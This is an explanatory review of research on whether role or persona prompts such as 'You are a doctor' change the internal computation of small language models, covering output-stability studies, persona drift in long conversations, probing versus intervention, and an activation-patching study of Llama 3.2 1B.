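# Role prompts in small language models and whether they change internal computation

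## What it would mean for a role prompt to change a model internally

A role prompt, or persona prompt, is an instruction that assigns a language model an identity, occupation or character, such as "You are a doctor." Developers usually put it in the system prompt, the text that comes before the user's first message and is meant to govern the whole conversation. A role prompt changes how the model writes; a model told it is a doctor may take on a clinical tone or recommend a blood test. What changes inside the model is less clear. The prompt might produce a stable internal change, specific to being a doctor, that shapes many kinds of answers. Or the word "doctor" might affect the output just as any other change of wording would. Language models can change their answers when someone moves a comma or reorders the options, which researchers call prompt sensitivity.

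Role prompts are very common. Neumann, Pi and Singh (2026), in *Who Controls the Conversation?*, collected 1,309 system prompts, some from companies' own documentation and most from public GitHub repositories. Sampedro Mazon, Yoon and Saad (2026), in *What Roles Do System Prompts Really Assign?*, report that over 90 percent of them contain role or identity instructions. But a language model classified the prompts, and the category is broad, including "helpful assistant" alongside writing tutors and customer service agents. Also, 1,107 of the prompts belong to single-purpose chatbots, which are built largely to fill a particular role.

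Getting a model to play a part superficially is easy. *personascope measuring how deeply llms adopt personas*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives the example of a model that introduces itself as Voldemort, whether the persona came from a prompt, from examples or from further training. Finding out how much else changes requires looking at the model's internal computation.

Researchers mostly study this in small models. "Small" has no agreed boundary. *The Rise of Small Language Models in Healthcare* (2025) sets the limit at 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets), because larger models typically need high-end hardware, while *Language Models for Materials Discovery and Sustainability* (2025) counts an 8-billion-parameter model as small. Most experiments on role prompts use models with roughly 1 to 8 billion parameters. These models are usually open-weight, meaning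 that anyone can download the parameters, even if the developer keeps the training data private. Without them, a researcher typically sees only the model's output text. *How Small is Enough?* (2025) notes that a model of about 10 billion parameters, stored at 16 bits each, runs on a single graphics card with 24 GB of memory. A laboratory with little money can therefore repeat an experiment thousands of times. Role-prompt studies tend to use slightly older models, such as Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen2.5-7B, rather than recent ones such as Qwen3.5-2B and Gemma-4-E2B.

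### From four words to a probability

Suppose the system prompt is "You are a doctor" and the user asks whether a patient with a cold should take antibiotics, yes or no. The model splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In most current models, each word of this role prompt is a single token. The model looks up a vector, a list of numbers, for each token. In the Llama-type model that *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) describes, each vector has 4,096 numbers and the model has 32 layers.

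This vector is the start of the residual stream, a running total to which every layer adds its output. A layer has two parts. Its attention heads copy information from earlier tokens to the current one. Its MLP layer (for multi-layer perceptron) then transforms the vector at the current token without looking at any other. For the vector h at token i, the two steps are:

h_i ← h_i + heads(h_1, …, h_i)

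h_i ← h_i + MLP(h_i)

The numbers that the model computes along the way, at a given layer and token, are its activations.

Each attention head uses three further vectors per token, a query, a key and a value. The match between the current token's query and an earlier token's key sets how much attention the earlier token gets, and the earlier token's value is the content the head brings over. Heads cannot use later tokens, so the activations at "You", "are" and "a" are the same whether the fourth word is "doctor" or "lawyer". The activations first differ at the fourth token, and only attention heads can carry that difference to the user's question and the answer. The model computes the role prompt's keys and values once and stores them in the key-value (KV) cache, where they are used for every new token of the answer.

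The heads can draw on the entire input only at the last token, where the model converts the residual stream into a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of all the results. If "No" had a logit of 2, "Yes" had a logit of 1 and the other tokens' probabilities were negligible, "No" would get a probability of 73 percent and "Yes" 27 percent. The model picks a token from this distribution, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

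### Measuring a difference

Two measures come up repeatedly in this research, one for activations and one for output probabilities.

Cosine similarity compares the directions of two vectors and ignores their lengths. It is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they are opposite. For the vectors (3, 4) and (4, 3), the products of matching entries add up to 24 and each vector has length 5, so the cosine is 24/25, or 0.96. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Sampedro Mazon and colleagues found a cosine of 0.98 to 0.99 between activations under an occupational role prompt and activations under the default prompt. The vector difference between them was about a tenth as long as a typical activation. By this measure, a role prompt changes the activations only a little, although a small change in the right direction can still alter an answer.

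Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another. It is the sum of p × ln(p/q) over all tokens, where p is a token's probability with the role prompt and q is its probability without it. The unit is the nat. If the model is evenly split between "Yes" and "No" without the prompt, and the prompt moves it to the 27 and 73 percent above, the divergence is 0.73 × ln(0.73/0.5) + 0.27 × ln(0.27/0.5), or about 0.11 nats. Swapping p and q gives 0.12, so the order matters.

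### Why the trivial answer is yes

In the literal sense, a role prompt almost surely changes a model's internal computation. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* that two different prompts almost surely produce different activations at the last token in standard transformer language models.

The proof treats the squared distance between the two final vectors as a function of the model's parameters. This function is real-analytic, a strong form of smoothness, so it is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of measure zero, which a random draw misses with probability one. To rule out the first case, the proof constructs one set of parameters that separates the prompts. If the prompts differ at an early token, for example, a single attention head can focus on that token and copy it to the end. Random initialization therefore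 avoids collisions, and the paper also shows that training by gradient descent does not create them.

In experiments, Nikolaou and colleagues compared about 5 billion pairs of prompts, drawn from a set of 100,000, and found no two with the same last-token activation. They counted a pair as a collision only if its activations were less than one millionth apart, and the closest pair in the final layer of Llama-3.1-8B was 0.62 apart. They also wrote an algorithm that recovers the exact prompt from the activations at all its tokens, and it made no errors on compressed versions of Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B.

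Adding "You are a doctor" to a prompt always changes a model's activations, but so does adding a stray full stop, so a difference in activations alone is not evidence of a role. *Before the Choice* (2026) makes the related, more general point that the input determines everything a deterministic model computes, so its hidden states contain no information that was not in the text. The open questions are how the model organizes that information and whether it uses it.

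### Reading activations and intervening on them

Researchers can study this by reading activations or by changing them and observing the effect on the output. Reading methods include measuring cosines and fitting a linear probe, a simple classifier trained to recover a property such as "the role is doctor" from the activations. Interventions include switching components off (ablation), adding a vector during generation (steering), and replacing an activation in one run with the matching one from another run (activation patching).

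Reading is easier, but it can find information that the model never uses. Each layer adds to the residual stream, and later layers need not act on what it added. Even the final scores can hold unused information, as *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) shows with a minimal example. Suppose a label Z is 0 or 1, and the model scores the first answer 0 and the second Z − 2. The second score is then −2 or −1, which identifies the label exactly, yet the model always gives the first answer.

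Something similar happens in real models. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) examined trials in which a model answered wrongly. In one condition, a linear probe on the final layer still recovered the right answer 74 percent of the time, 37 times the rate expected by chance.

*Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) compared the two approaches directly in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, which is slightly above the small range. The model had to judge factual statements as true or false under an instruction to answer incorrectly, while a linear probe predicted from its activations whether each statement was true. A sparse autoencoder, which is a separately trained network, split the activations into 16,384 directions, or features. The researchers ranked these features in two ways, by how heavily the probe weighted them and by how sensitive the model's answer was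 to them. The top features in the two rankings overlapped by only about 12 percent. Removing features that ranked high in both reversed the model's answer on 13 to 27 percent of statements, depending on how many were removed. Removing features that only the probe relied on reversed the answer on 6 percent of statements, and removing random features reversed it on 1 percent.

The effective intervention was small. It removed 5.7 percent of the residual stream's length on average and moved the output distribution by 0.11 nats, about as much as the shift from an even split to 73 percent in the antibiotics example. The contrast was weaker when the researchers chose features on one half of the data and tested them on the other, with 12 percent of answers reversed against 8.5 percent. The study concerns truth, not roles, but it suggests that finding "doctor" in a model's activations isn't enough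 to conclude that the model is using it.

Interventions can also mislead. A large enough change breaks the model, which also changes its answers, so Tiwari and colleagues checked that the output was still a valid "True" or "False". Sampedro Mazon and colleagues, drawing on earlier research, caution that an intervention can also work through a route the model does not normally use. Probes, in turn, can miss information that affects the model's output. In image models trained to count objects, *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) found that swapping some middle-layer activations changed the prediction, even though probes could recover little about the count from them.

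### Role pathways and five tests

The strongest claim one could make about a role prompt is that it engages a role pathway, a set of internal components that carries one role's influence on the output and matters less for other roles. For example, some attention heads would belong to a doctor pathway if switching them off removed the effect of "You are a doctor" but weakened the effect of "You are a lawyer" less. If switching them off removed both effects equally, they would be general machinery for following role instructions. *Tracing the Persona Circuit* proposes a general mechanism that would work for any character, in which the model collects information about the requested character, combines it into an intention and then expresses that intention in words.

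Sampedro Mazon and colleagues argue that an application needs a role to be stable across runs, separable from related roles and persistent over a conversation. Five tests can help answer the broader question of what changes inside the model.

1. The role leaves a trace that a researcher can tell apart from the traces of other roles. All roles have to answer the same questions here, because otherwise the comparison may only pick up the difference between medical and legal subject matter. Close pairs such as doctor and nurse are harder than doctor and pirate, and more informative. Reading activations is enough for this test.

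2. The model uses the trace to produce its output. Only an intervention can show this, ideally with a random change of the same size as a control and a check that the model still writes sensibly.

3. The trace, or the set of components that carries it, is specific to the role. Removing it should hurt the doctor role clearly more than the lawyer role. A result that passes the second test and fails this one points to general role-following.

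4. The effect survives rewording and new tasks. "Act as a physician" should engage much the same components as "You are a doctor", and a finding from multiple-choice questions should hold when the model writes a letter to a patient. This is the test that most directly separates a role from ordinary prompt sensitivity.

5. The effect lasts through a conversation. The stored keys and values of the role prompt stay the same as the conversation grows, but they compete with more and more other text. Earlier work cited by Sampedro Mazon and colleagues found that system-prompt instructions can drift within eight rounds. The default persona can slip too: in models of 27 to 70 billion parameters, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, found that emotionally charged conversations moved activations away from the usual assistant character.

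Passing one test does not guarantee passing the next. Sampedro Mazon and colleagues could use Llama-3.1-8B's activations to distinguish even closely related occupations, but adding a role's direction back into the model barely changed what it wrote.

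## How stable role effects are in the model's answers

Researchers can test from a model's answers alone whether a role's effect persists through rewording, new tasks and a long conversation. The results show which effects researchers studying the model's internals need to explain. If the effect of "You are a doctor" changes whenever the question's layout changes, the model may have no stable internal structure for the doctor role.

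### Expert roles and accuracy

Early studies mostly tested whether a role makes a model more accurate. Prompts such as "Act as a doctor" were popular advice by mid-2023. Zheng, Pei and colleagues (2024), in *When "A Helpful Assistant" Is Not Really Helpful*, found that personas in system prompts did not improve accuracy on factual questions. Other studies had different results, but many were hard to compare. Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Personas*, reviewed 21 papers that used personas to improve performance. Fifteen of them tested only OpenAI models, and some had no baseline without a persona.

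The same team then tested nine open-weight models on 27 tasks, with 21,575 questions on factual knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. They set the temperature to zero, so each model always picked its top-scoring token. They judged the personas by three criteria.

Expertise advantage is accuracy with a relevant expert persona, such as "You are an expert in biology", minus accuracy with no persona. It should be zero or more. Robustness is the accuracy difference for the worst persona in a group that should make no difference, such as "Your name is Gustavo" or "Your favorite color is green". It should be zero.

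Fidelity, the third criterion, is the degree to which accuracy follows the persona's stated ability, for example by rising from "uneducated" to "graduate level education". It is measured with Kendall's τ, which is the share of persona pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order. Three education levels make three pairs, so if two are in the right order and one is in the wrong order, τ is 1/3.

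The table gives the number of tasks, out of 27, on which accuracy changed significantly.

| Model | Expert persona raised accuracy | Expert persona lowered accuracy | Worst of 12 names lowered accuracy | Worst of 6 colours lowered accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 2 | 0 | 4 | 7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 5 | 1 | 6 | 11 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 3 | 1 | 14 | 4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 5 | 2 | 7 | 9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5 | 3 | 16 | 14 |
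| Gemma-2-9B | 5 | 3 | 9 | 8 |
| Gemma-2-27B | 3 | 3 | 13 | 8 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 9 | 3 | 11 | 13 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 3 | 2 | 11 | 7 |

On most tasks, an expert persona made no significant difference, which fits the 2024 result. Irrelevant details, such as names and colours, were more of a problem. In Llama-3.1-8B, the expert persona changed accuracy on 8 tasks, while the worst name lowered it on 16. The comparison is not quite fair, because picking the worst of 12 names gives more chances of a low score than testing a single expert prompt. But a regression that averaged over the names and colours also found significant drops. In the worst cases, accuracy fell by almost 30 percentage points, and larger models were not significantly more robust.

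Accuracy followed the stated education level on 24 of 27 tasks in Llama-3.1-8B, but on only 5 in Llama-3.2-3B. The expert's field mattered less. In every model, accuracy on most tasks showed no significant ordering among experts in the right field, a related field and an unrelated one. Averaged over all models and tasks, each step closer to the right field raised accuracy by 0.2 percentage points, compared with 0.7 for each step in education and 0.8 for each step in specialization (from "math" to "abstract algebra", for example). The small effect of field makes it harder to believe that these models have a role pathway specific to one profession.

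Luz de Araujo and colleagues also tried to fix the problem with three prompting methods. In the first, they told the model to match the persona's expertise and ignore irrelevant attributes. In the second, the model answered without a persona and then revised that answer in character. The third combined the two. These methods made the two largest models, Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen2.5-72B, more robust, and expert personas still did not lower their accuracy. In the smaller models, both expert and irrelevant personas lowered accuracy on more tasks than without these methods.

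### Changing the prompt around the role

Those experiments changed the persona and kept the rest of the prompt nearly fixed. *Persona Non Grata* (Guerra-Solano and Li, 2026) instead tested each persona in 48 settings, which combined four ways of phrasing the persona, four ways of asking the question and three temperatures. It used 41 personas, counting no persona as one, and about 5,000 multiple-choice questions. The persona could be just "a lawyer" or a longer instruction to adopt a lawyer's identity, and the question could ask for the option number alone or for an explanation first.

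They measured instability in several ways. One was the average difference in accuracy between two settings. A stricter one was question instability, which looks at individual questions:

question instability = 1 − (questions answered correctly in all 48 settings) / (questions answered correctly in at least one)

They calculated both for each persona and then averaged over personas.

| Model | Mean accuracy | Average accuracy difference between settings | Question instability |
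|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 35.1% | 3.7 points | 99.96% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 43.7% | 6.6 points | 98.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 67.8% | 1.0 points | 57.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 63.3% | 3.0 points | 78.3% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 73.7% | 1.6 points | 52.8% |

The last column overstates how unstable the models' answers are. If a model had an independent 95 percent chance of answering each question correctly in each setting, it would get only 0.95^48, or about 9 percent, of the questions right in all 48 settings, and its question instability would be 91 percent. Llama-3.2-1B also answers only 35 percent of questions correctly, so some of its correct answers are probably lucky guesses. The accuracy differences better indicate how much a user would notice, and they are small in Qwen2.5-7B.

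Changing how the question was asked caused more instability than changing the persona's wording or the temperature. Occupational personas were about as unstable as demographic ones, even on questions in their own field. In all five models, which personas did best and worst changed between a stable setting and an unstable one, so a claim such as "the lawyer persona does best" may hold only for one prompt format.

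Guerra-Solano and Li averaged instability over all the personas, and they note that their measures capture instability in persona experiments, not instability that the persona alone causes. A model with no role might be nearly as unstable. The study therefore shows that small models' answers under a role are sensitive to the prompt, but not how much of that sensitivity comes from the role.

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?*, looked for regularities in persona effects. They varied 57 persona attributes, such as age, values and risk tolerance, and had the model choose between answers A and B. They measured each effect as the change in log odds, the natural logarithm of the ratio of A's probability to B's. If a cautious persona makes the answers equally likely and a risk-tolerant persona makes A three times as likely as B, the effect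 is ln 3, or about 1.1.

They measured each effect in seven pairs of models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Each pair consisted of a base model, which has only learned to continue text, and a version with further training to follow instructions. A multiplier, or gain, related the two:

effect after training ≈ gain × effect in the base model

Zhou and colleagues tested whether training scales every persona effect by the same factor, or gain. They compared a single gain for all attributes and tasks with 171 separate gains, one for each attribute in each of three tasks (opinions, decisions and social judgments). They fitted the gains on 181 questions and tested them on 45 new ones.

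A single gain accounted for 62 to 79 percent of the squared size of the effects, depending on the model. Separate gains improved on this by 3.1 percentage points in OLMo-3 and 1.3 in Qwen2.5, with no reliably measurable improvement in the other five pairs. So persona effects carry over to new questions in a fairly simple way, as long as one already knows the base model's effect on those questions.

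The finer pattern did not carry over between models. When the researchers rescaled one model's separate gains for another model, the predictions were worse than with a single gain in 40 of 42 cases, and significantly worse in 29. Adding a second adjustable number removed the losses but brought no significant benefit.

Rewording the prompt also changed the role effects. In all six model pairs tested, gains fitted to the new wording predicted the effects better than rescaled gains from the old wording. Changing only the worked examples in the prompt altered the effects less, and in four of the six pairs the old pattern still helped predict them. In the base models, a single trait kept only 2 to 10 percent of its original effect when it appeared in a full personal profile.

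The gains before and after rewording had correlations of 0.97 to 0.99, but these fell to between 0.15 and 0.63 after Zhou and colleagues subtracted the average gain, which all attributes share. A large common part can make two sets of numbers look alike even when the part that distinguishes one persona from another has changed. In internal studies, the cosines of 0.98 to 0.99 between activations with and without a role prompt could hide differences in the same way.

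### Evidence that the role outweighs the wording

Other studies find roles much more stable. In *Stable Personas*, Gonnermann-Müller, Haase and colleagues (2026) gave seven models a persona with high, moderate or low symptoms of attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), or no persona. They wrote each persona as a text, as a set of ratings and as a paraphrase. In each of 3,473 separate conversations, a model described a typical workday and filled in a 12-item ADHD questionnaire scored from 0 to 36. Three language models then rated the workday descriptions on a matching scale without seeing the persona. Five psychologists rated 20 of the descriptions, and their average ratings agreed closely with those of the language models.

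Average questionnaire scores were 1.2 for the low persona, 18.5 for the moderate one and 29.0 for the high one. The persona explained 92.3 percent of the variance (a measure of spread) in questionnaire scores and 89.5 percent in the outside ratings. The choice of model explained 0.3 and 2.6 percent, and how the prompt was written explained 0.5 and 0.6 percent. Most of the rest was variation between repeated runs.

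These percentages depend on how different the personas are. The persona averages ran from 1 to 29, so almost any other effect will look small by comparison. Wording still mattered for the moderate persona, which scored 15.1 on the questionnaire when the prompt used ratings and 21.1 when it used text. The high persona instead scored higher with ratings (30.1) than with text (28.2). The statistical model gave each prompt format a single random intercept, a shift in score that was the same for every persona, so shifts in opposite directions partly cancelled out and were not fully counted in the prompt's share.

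The study also tested no small models, and the smallest of known size was Llama 3.3 70B. The study's results show that a strongly described persona can outweigh the wording in large models, but Llama-3.2-1B may behave differently.

In *Personas Differ from Native-Language Generation*, Won and Hu (2026) asked eight models, including a small one, for advice on 600 interpersonal problems, covering 12 languages besides English. In one condition, the model answered in English as, for example, "a native Korean speaker". In the other, it answered in Korean, and the researchers had the answer translated into English. The persona answers used more positive and social language than the translated ones, but were less concrete and gave less practical guidance.

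To test whether the persona's wording affected the results, the comparison was repeated on 100 problems with gemma-4-E4B-it, a small open model, and Claude Opus 4.6, a large proprietary one. The test used the original persona and two variants, one adding that the speaker "grew up using that language" and the other that the speaker "currently uses that language". Of 17 linguistic measures, 14 kept the same direction under all three wordings, and the other three changed direction only where the difference was not significant. All eight measures of practical guidance stayed lower for the persona, though the size of several effects varied with the wording.

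This is good evidence that a persona's effect on style can survive small changes of wording. However, both variants changed very little, keeping the original sentence and adding a clause. The comparison was also with answers in another language, not with answers without a persona. The results also pooled the two models, which can differ a lot. In the full study, the native-speaker persona reduced practical guidance by 1.29 standard deviations in gemma-4-E4B-it but by only 0.15 in Claude Opus 4.6, compared with each model's ordinary English answers.

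The models also had to choose between confronting the other person, withdrawing and finding a less direct approach. Compared with answering in the other language, the persona raised Claude's rate of confrontation from 19.3 to 30.4 percent. In gemma-4-E4B-it the rate barely changed, from 18.7 to 18.0 percent. The small model therefore probably contributed little to the finding that all three wordings made the models more confrontational.

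### Why the measures disagree

These studies disagree partly because they used different models and partly because they measured different things. The same model could look stable on a questionnaire and unstable on a test of accuracy.

Questionnaire answers are the easiest for a role to influence. If the prompt describes someone who is often distracted and the questionnaire asks about distraction, the model can answer by carrying information over from the prompt, without any broader change in how it writes or reasons. Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues found a large gap between self-description and behaviour even with no persona. The models' self-ratings averaged 14.7 out of 36, but their workday descriptions scored only 2.2.

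Style measures add up small effects over many words. If a role raises the chance of a friendly word from 2 to 3 percent at each token, the expected number of friendly words in 300 tokens rises from 6 to 9. The role's effect is clearer in this total than in any single word, and a slightly different prompt is unlikely to reverse the increase.

At temperature zero, a role changes accuracy only if it changes which answer has the highest logit. In the antibiotics example, "No" had a logit of 2 and "Yes" had a logit of 1. A role that lowers the logit for "No" by 0.5 reduces its probability from 73 to 62 percent, but the model still answers "No". If the two logits had been only 0.3 apart, the same shift would have changed the answer. A role therefore changes accuracy mainly on questions where the model was already close to a tie, and on those questions a new layout or an irrelevant name can change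 the answer too. Some gains and losses across questions also cancel out. Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy differed by only about 1 percentage point between settings on average, but of the questions it answered correctly at least once, it answered well over half incorrectly at least once.

Zhou and colleagues avoided the threshold by using log odds, which can shift even when the answer stays the same. This may be one reason they found more regularity than the accuracy studies did. They point out, though, that first-token probabilities do not always match the answer a model gives when it writes freely.

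### Long conversations

Most of these tests used a single question and answer. Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025), in *Persistent Personas?*, followed roles through conversations of more than 100 rounds. They tested seven models, including Gemma 3 4B, Qwen3 4B and Llama-Nemotron 8B, with eight fictional characters, among them the vampire Lestat and the computer HAL 9000. In each conversation, the user either interviewed the character or asked for ordinary help, such as a recipe or a travel plan.

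The researchers cut each conversation at ten points, ranging from 0 to 102 rounds, and added the same test questions after each cut so that they could compare the answers. Another language model rated how well the answers fitted the character.

The roles faded as the conversations went on. In conversations about ordinary tasks, the character's knowledge, style and consistency were significantly worse by round 7 and never recovered. In interviews, they became significantly worse only in the last rounds. Answers to personality questions moved away from the character and towards the answers the same model gave with no persona. The number of word patterns that distinguished the two sets of answers fell by 41 percent. So the models returned to their usual behaviour as the role weakened, rather than becoming erratic.

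The conversations fitted within every model's context window, the most text it can take in, so the role prompt was always available. Luz de Araujo and colleagues suggest that the role prompt's influence is diluted as the conversation grows. Larger models lost less of the character, but even the largest lost a significant amount. Few real conversations last this long, but the early decline in task-based conversations happens at lengths common in normal use.

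*Stable Personas* ran a shorter test in which a persona stayed stable on one measure and faded on another. Over 18 turns, the high-ADHD persona's questionnaire score hardly changed, from 28.2 at turn 6 to 28.4 at turn 18, but outside ratings of what the model wrote fell from 17.5 to 14.0. The conversation may have drifted away from topics that would show ADHD, or the raters may have judged longer texts differently. Repeating identical questions, as *Persistent Personas?* did, largely rules out topic drift. The model seems to still use the prompt easily when asked about it directly, while the prompt's influence on everything else it writes declines.

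### What output tests cannot show

Zhou and colleagues state that their experiments "do not identify the mechanism" behind the changes they measured, and neither does any other study that looks only at answers.

A model can give the same answer through different computation. For example, it may say that a patient with a cold should not take antibiotics whether or not the prompt includes "You are a doctor". Without the role, it might rely on a common association between colds and viruses. Adding the role might lead it to use other medical associations or make it more cautious about recommending drugs. An accuracy test would show no effect in either case.

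The fading of a role's effect is ambiguous in the same way. As the conversation grows, the attention heads might bring over less information from the role prompt, or they might bring over just as much while newer text outweighs it in the final scores. Either would produce the same gradual return to the default style.

Different answers can also come from shared computation. A model may give very different advice about a workplace injury as a doctor than as a lawyer, even if it uses the same attention heads to process the occupation and the same MLP layers to turn it into suitable words. Only the input to those components would differ. The single gain that fitted most persona effects in Zhou and colleagues' study is equally compatible with shared components of this kind and with many separate mechanisms that training happened to strengthen by similar amounts.

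## Changing one word of the role in a 1-billion-parameter model

Changing only one word of the prompt makes a role's influence inside a model easier to trace, because every later difference in the activations must come from that word. In *Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching*, Poonia and Jain (2025) did this with Llama 3.2 1B, which has 16 layers with 32 attention heads each. They repeated some of the experiments in Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen2.5 1.5B.

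The role prompts had the form "You are a [adjective] student", with 16 adjectives. Four were racial or national (Asian, Indian, African, British), four were colours (White, Black, Brown, Yellow), four were positive (good, intelligent, bright, sharp) and four were negative (bad, dull, stupid, dumb). Each adjective was a single token. The baseline prompt was "You are a helpful assistant".

The questions came from MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark covering 57 subjects. Poonia and Jain give the total number of questions as 14,024, though their counts add up to 14,042. The prompt contained no worked examples and ended with "The best answer is", so the model's next token was its answer (A, B, C or D).

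### A very small effect on the answers

On average, the probability Llama 3.2 1B gave the correct answer was 0.27 percentage points lower with a negative adjective than with a positive one. If the model sampled its answers from these probabilities, it would answer about 38 fewer of the 14,042 questions correctly. The difference is statistically significant (t = 11.7) because averaging over so many questions can reveal even a tiny shift.

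The four positive adjectives had the four highest averages in Llama 3.2 1B. The order was less neat in Llama 3.2 3B, where "stupid" ranked above "good". The racial and colour identities showed no clear pattern. "Asian" and "White" ranked fairly high in all three models, but the ranks of "British" and "Brown" varied widely. Among the 16 adjectives, "British" was 13th in Llama 3.2 1B and 5th in Qwen2.5 1.5B, while "Brown" was 13th in Llama 3.2 3B and 2nd in Qwen2.5 1.5B.

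To study the model's internal computation, Poonia and Jain chose ten pairs of roles and, for each pair, found the questions that the model answered correctly under only one of the two roles. These are the counts for Llama 3.2 1B.

| First role | Second role | Correct only with first | Correct only with second | Share of all questions | Other words that differ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian student | Indian student | 164 | 149 | 2.2% | none |
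| White student | Black student | 188 | 157 | 2.5% | none |
| good student | bad student | 272 | 245 | 3.7% | none |
| good student | sharp student | 71 | 72 | 1.0% | none |
| dumb student | bad student | 237 | 255 | 3.5% | none |
| Asian student | Yellow student | 185 | 198 | 2.7% | an/a |
| Indian student | Brown student | 203 | 203 | 2.9% | an/a |
| African student | British student | 197 | 195 | 2.8% | an/a |
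| helpful assistant | Asian student | 262 | 227 | 3.5% | a/an, assistant/student |
| helpful assistant | White student | 300 | 246 | 3.9% | assistant/student |

In every pair, the gains and losses nearly cancel out. Changing "bad" to "good" corrected 272 of the model's answers but made 245 others wrong. If each of those 517 answers had been equally likely to change in either direction, a split at least this uneven would happen about a quarter of the time.

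The number of changed results also does not depend only on how similar the words are in meaning. "Dumb" and "bad" both describe a weak student, yet switching between them changed the result on 492 questions, almost as many as switching between "good" and "bad". Switching between "good" and "sharp", which are also close in meaning, changed the result on only 143.

### How activation patching works

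As Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe it, activation patching needs three runs. For a question that the model gets right as a good student and wrong as a bad one, they are:

1. The clean run. The model reads the prompt with "good student", and the researcher saves its activations.

2. The corrupted run. The model reads the same prompt with "bad student", and the researcher records the logits of the four answers.

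3. The patched run. The model reads the "bad student" prompt again, but the researcher overwrites the output of one component, such as the third MLP layer, with its saved output from the clean run. All later layers then work with the replaced values.

If the model's output in the patched run moves back towards the correct answer, the component carries some of the difference between "good" and "bad" that affects the answer. The researcher repeats the patched run for each component of interest.

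The corrupted prompt is a normal prompt, despite its name. An older method adds random noise to the word's vector instead of swapping the word. Zhang and Nanda found that the two methods can identify different components as important, and they suspect that the noise disrupts the model's normal computation. In their tests of factual recall in GPT-2 XL, noise made the most important MLP layers look two to five times as influential as swapping words did. Poonia and Jain used the safer method, swapping words.

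A patched component can affect the answer in two ways. Its direct effect comes from what it adds to the residual stream at the last token, where the model computes the logits. Its indirect effect comes from changing what later layers compute. The patched run measures the total of both.

Poonia and Jain isolated the direct effect by editing the residual stream at the end of the corrupted run, just before the final normalization step. They subtracted the component's corrupted output and added its clean output, so the change could not affect any later layer. The indirect effect is the total effect minus the direct effect.

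### Scoring a patch

Poonia and Jain scored each patch with the relative logit difference, Δ_r. It is the change in the correct answer's logit minus the change in the average logit of all four answers:

Δ_r = [l_correct(P) − l_correct(C)] − [mean(l_A, …, l_D)(P) − mean(l_A, …, l_D)(C)]

Here l is a logit, P is the patched run and C is the corrupted run. Suppose A is correct and the logits for A to D in the corrupted run are 2.0, 2.2, 1.0 and 0.8, so the model answers B. After patching, they are 2.5, 2.1, 1.1 and 0.7. The logit for A rises by 0.5 and the average logit rises from 1.5 to 1.6, so Δ_r is 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4. The model now answers A, whose probability among the four options rises from 35 to 48 percent.

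Subtracting the average removes changes that raise or lower all four answers equally. It also helps with a problem that *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes. A common alternative measure, the correct answer's logit minus that of one wrong answer, can improve when a patch merely damages the model. If a patch flattened all four logits in the example to 1.5, the gap between A and B would go from −0.2 to 0, which would count as an improvement, while Δ_r would be −0.5.

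However, Δ_r would rise if only C and D became less likely, even if A was still behind B. Poonia and Jain therefore also counted how often a patch made the correct answer the most likely one.

### The proposed route through the model

For each pair, Poonia and Jain patched only questions that the model answered correctly with the first role and incorrectly with the second. In Llama 3.2 1B, MLP layers 1 to 3 and attention layers 9 to 11 had consistently larger total effects across all ten pairs. Poonia and Jain propose that the early MLP layers turn the role word into a richer representation, which the middle attention layers then use to influence the answer.

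They tested the first part by patching MLP layers only at the role word instead of at every token. For the first MLP layer, this had nearly the same effect as patching all tokens. From the second layer on, the effect at the role word fell off quickly. So most of the enrichment at the role word seems to happen in the first layer. Layers 2 and 3 may matter more at other tokens, such as "student", where attention heads have already copied some of the information.

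Only MLP layers near the end of the model had a direct effect on the answer. The architecture largely guarantees that early layers have none, because a direct effect has to come from the last token and the role word is near the start of the prompt. Anything the first MLP layer adds at the role word can reach the answer only through attention heads.

Patching the same layers in Llama 3.2 3B gave broadly similar results. Qwen2.5 1.5B also showed large effects in its first attention layer and 18th MLP layer, which Poonia and Jain do not explain.

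They conclude that early MLP layers process meaning as well as syntax, because swapping one adjective for another doesn't change the sentence's grammar. This does not quite follow, since the first MLP layer would give different outputs for any two different words. Better evidence is that patching had noticeably smaller effects for "good" and "sharp" than for other pairs in all three models. The layer may be treating similar words similarly, but the two words could also have had similar vectors before they reached the first layer.

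### Individual attention heads

In Llama 3.2 1B, Poonia and Jain also patched each attention head separately. They lacked the computing power and time to repeat this in the other two models, so it is unknown whether those models have similar heads.

Of the 512 heads, they identified eight that moved the model strongly towards the correct answer and four that moved it strongly away. All twelve were in layers 9 to 15. They then measured each head's attention to the role word, weighted by the content the head copied, on five questions per subject. They subtracted the average over all identities to find which ones received more attention than usual.

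Five of the twelve heads consistently attended more to racial identities: head 25 in layers 9 and 10, head 26 in layer 11, and heads 3 and 14 in layer 13. Three of these also attended more to colour identities, but less consistently. Head 16 in layer 13 attended more only to colours, and head 25 in layer 15 attended more to positive and negative adjectives at early tokens. Poonia and Jain sorted the heads by hand, based on the attention patterns, so the categories involve some judgement.

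A head's attention to a word also does not determine how the head affects the answer. Heads 3 and 16 in layer 13 were among the four heads that, when patched, moved the model away from the correct answer.
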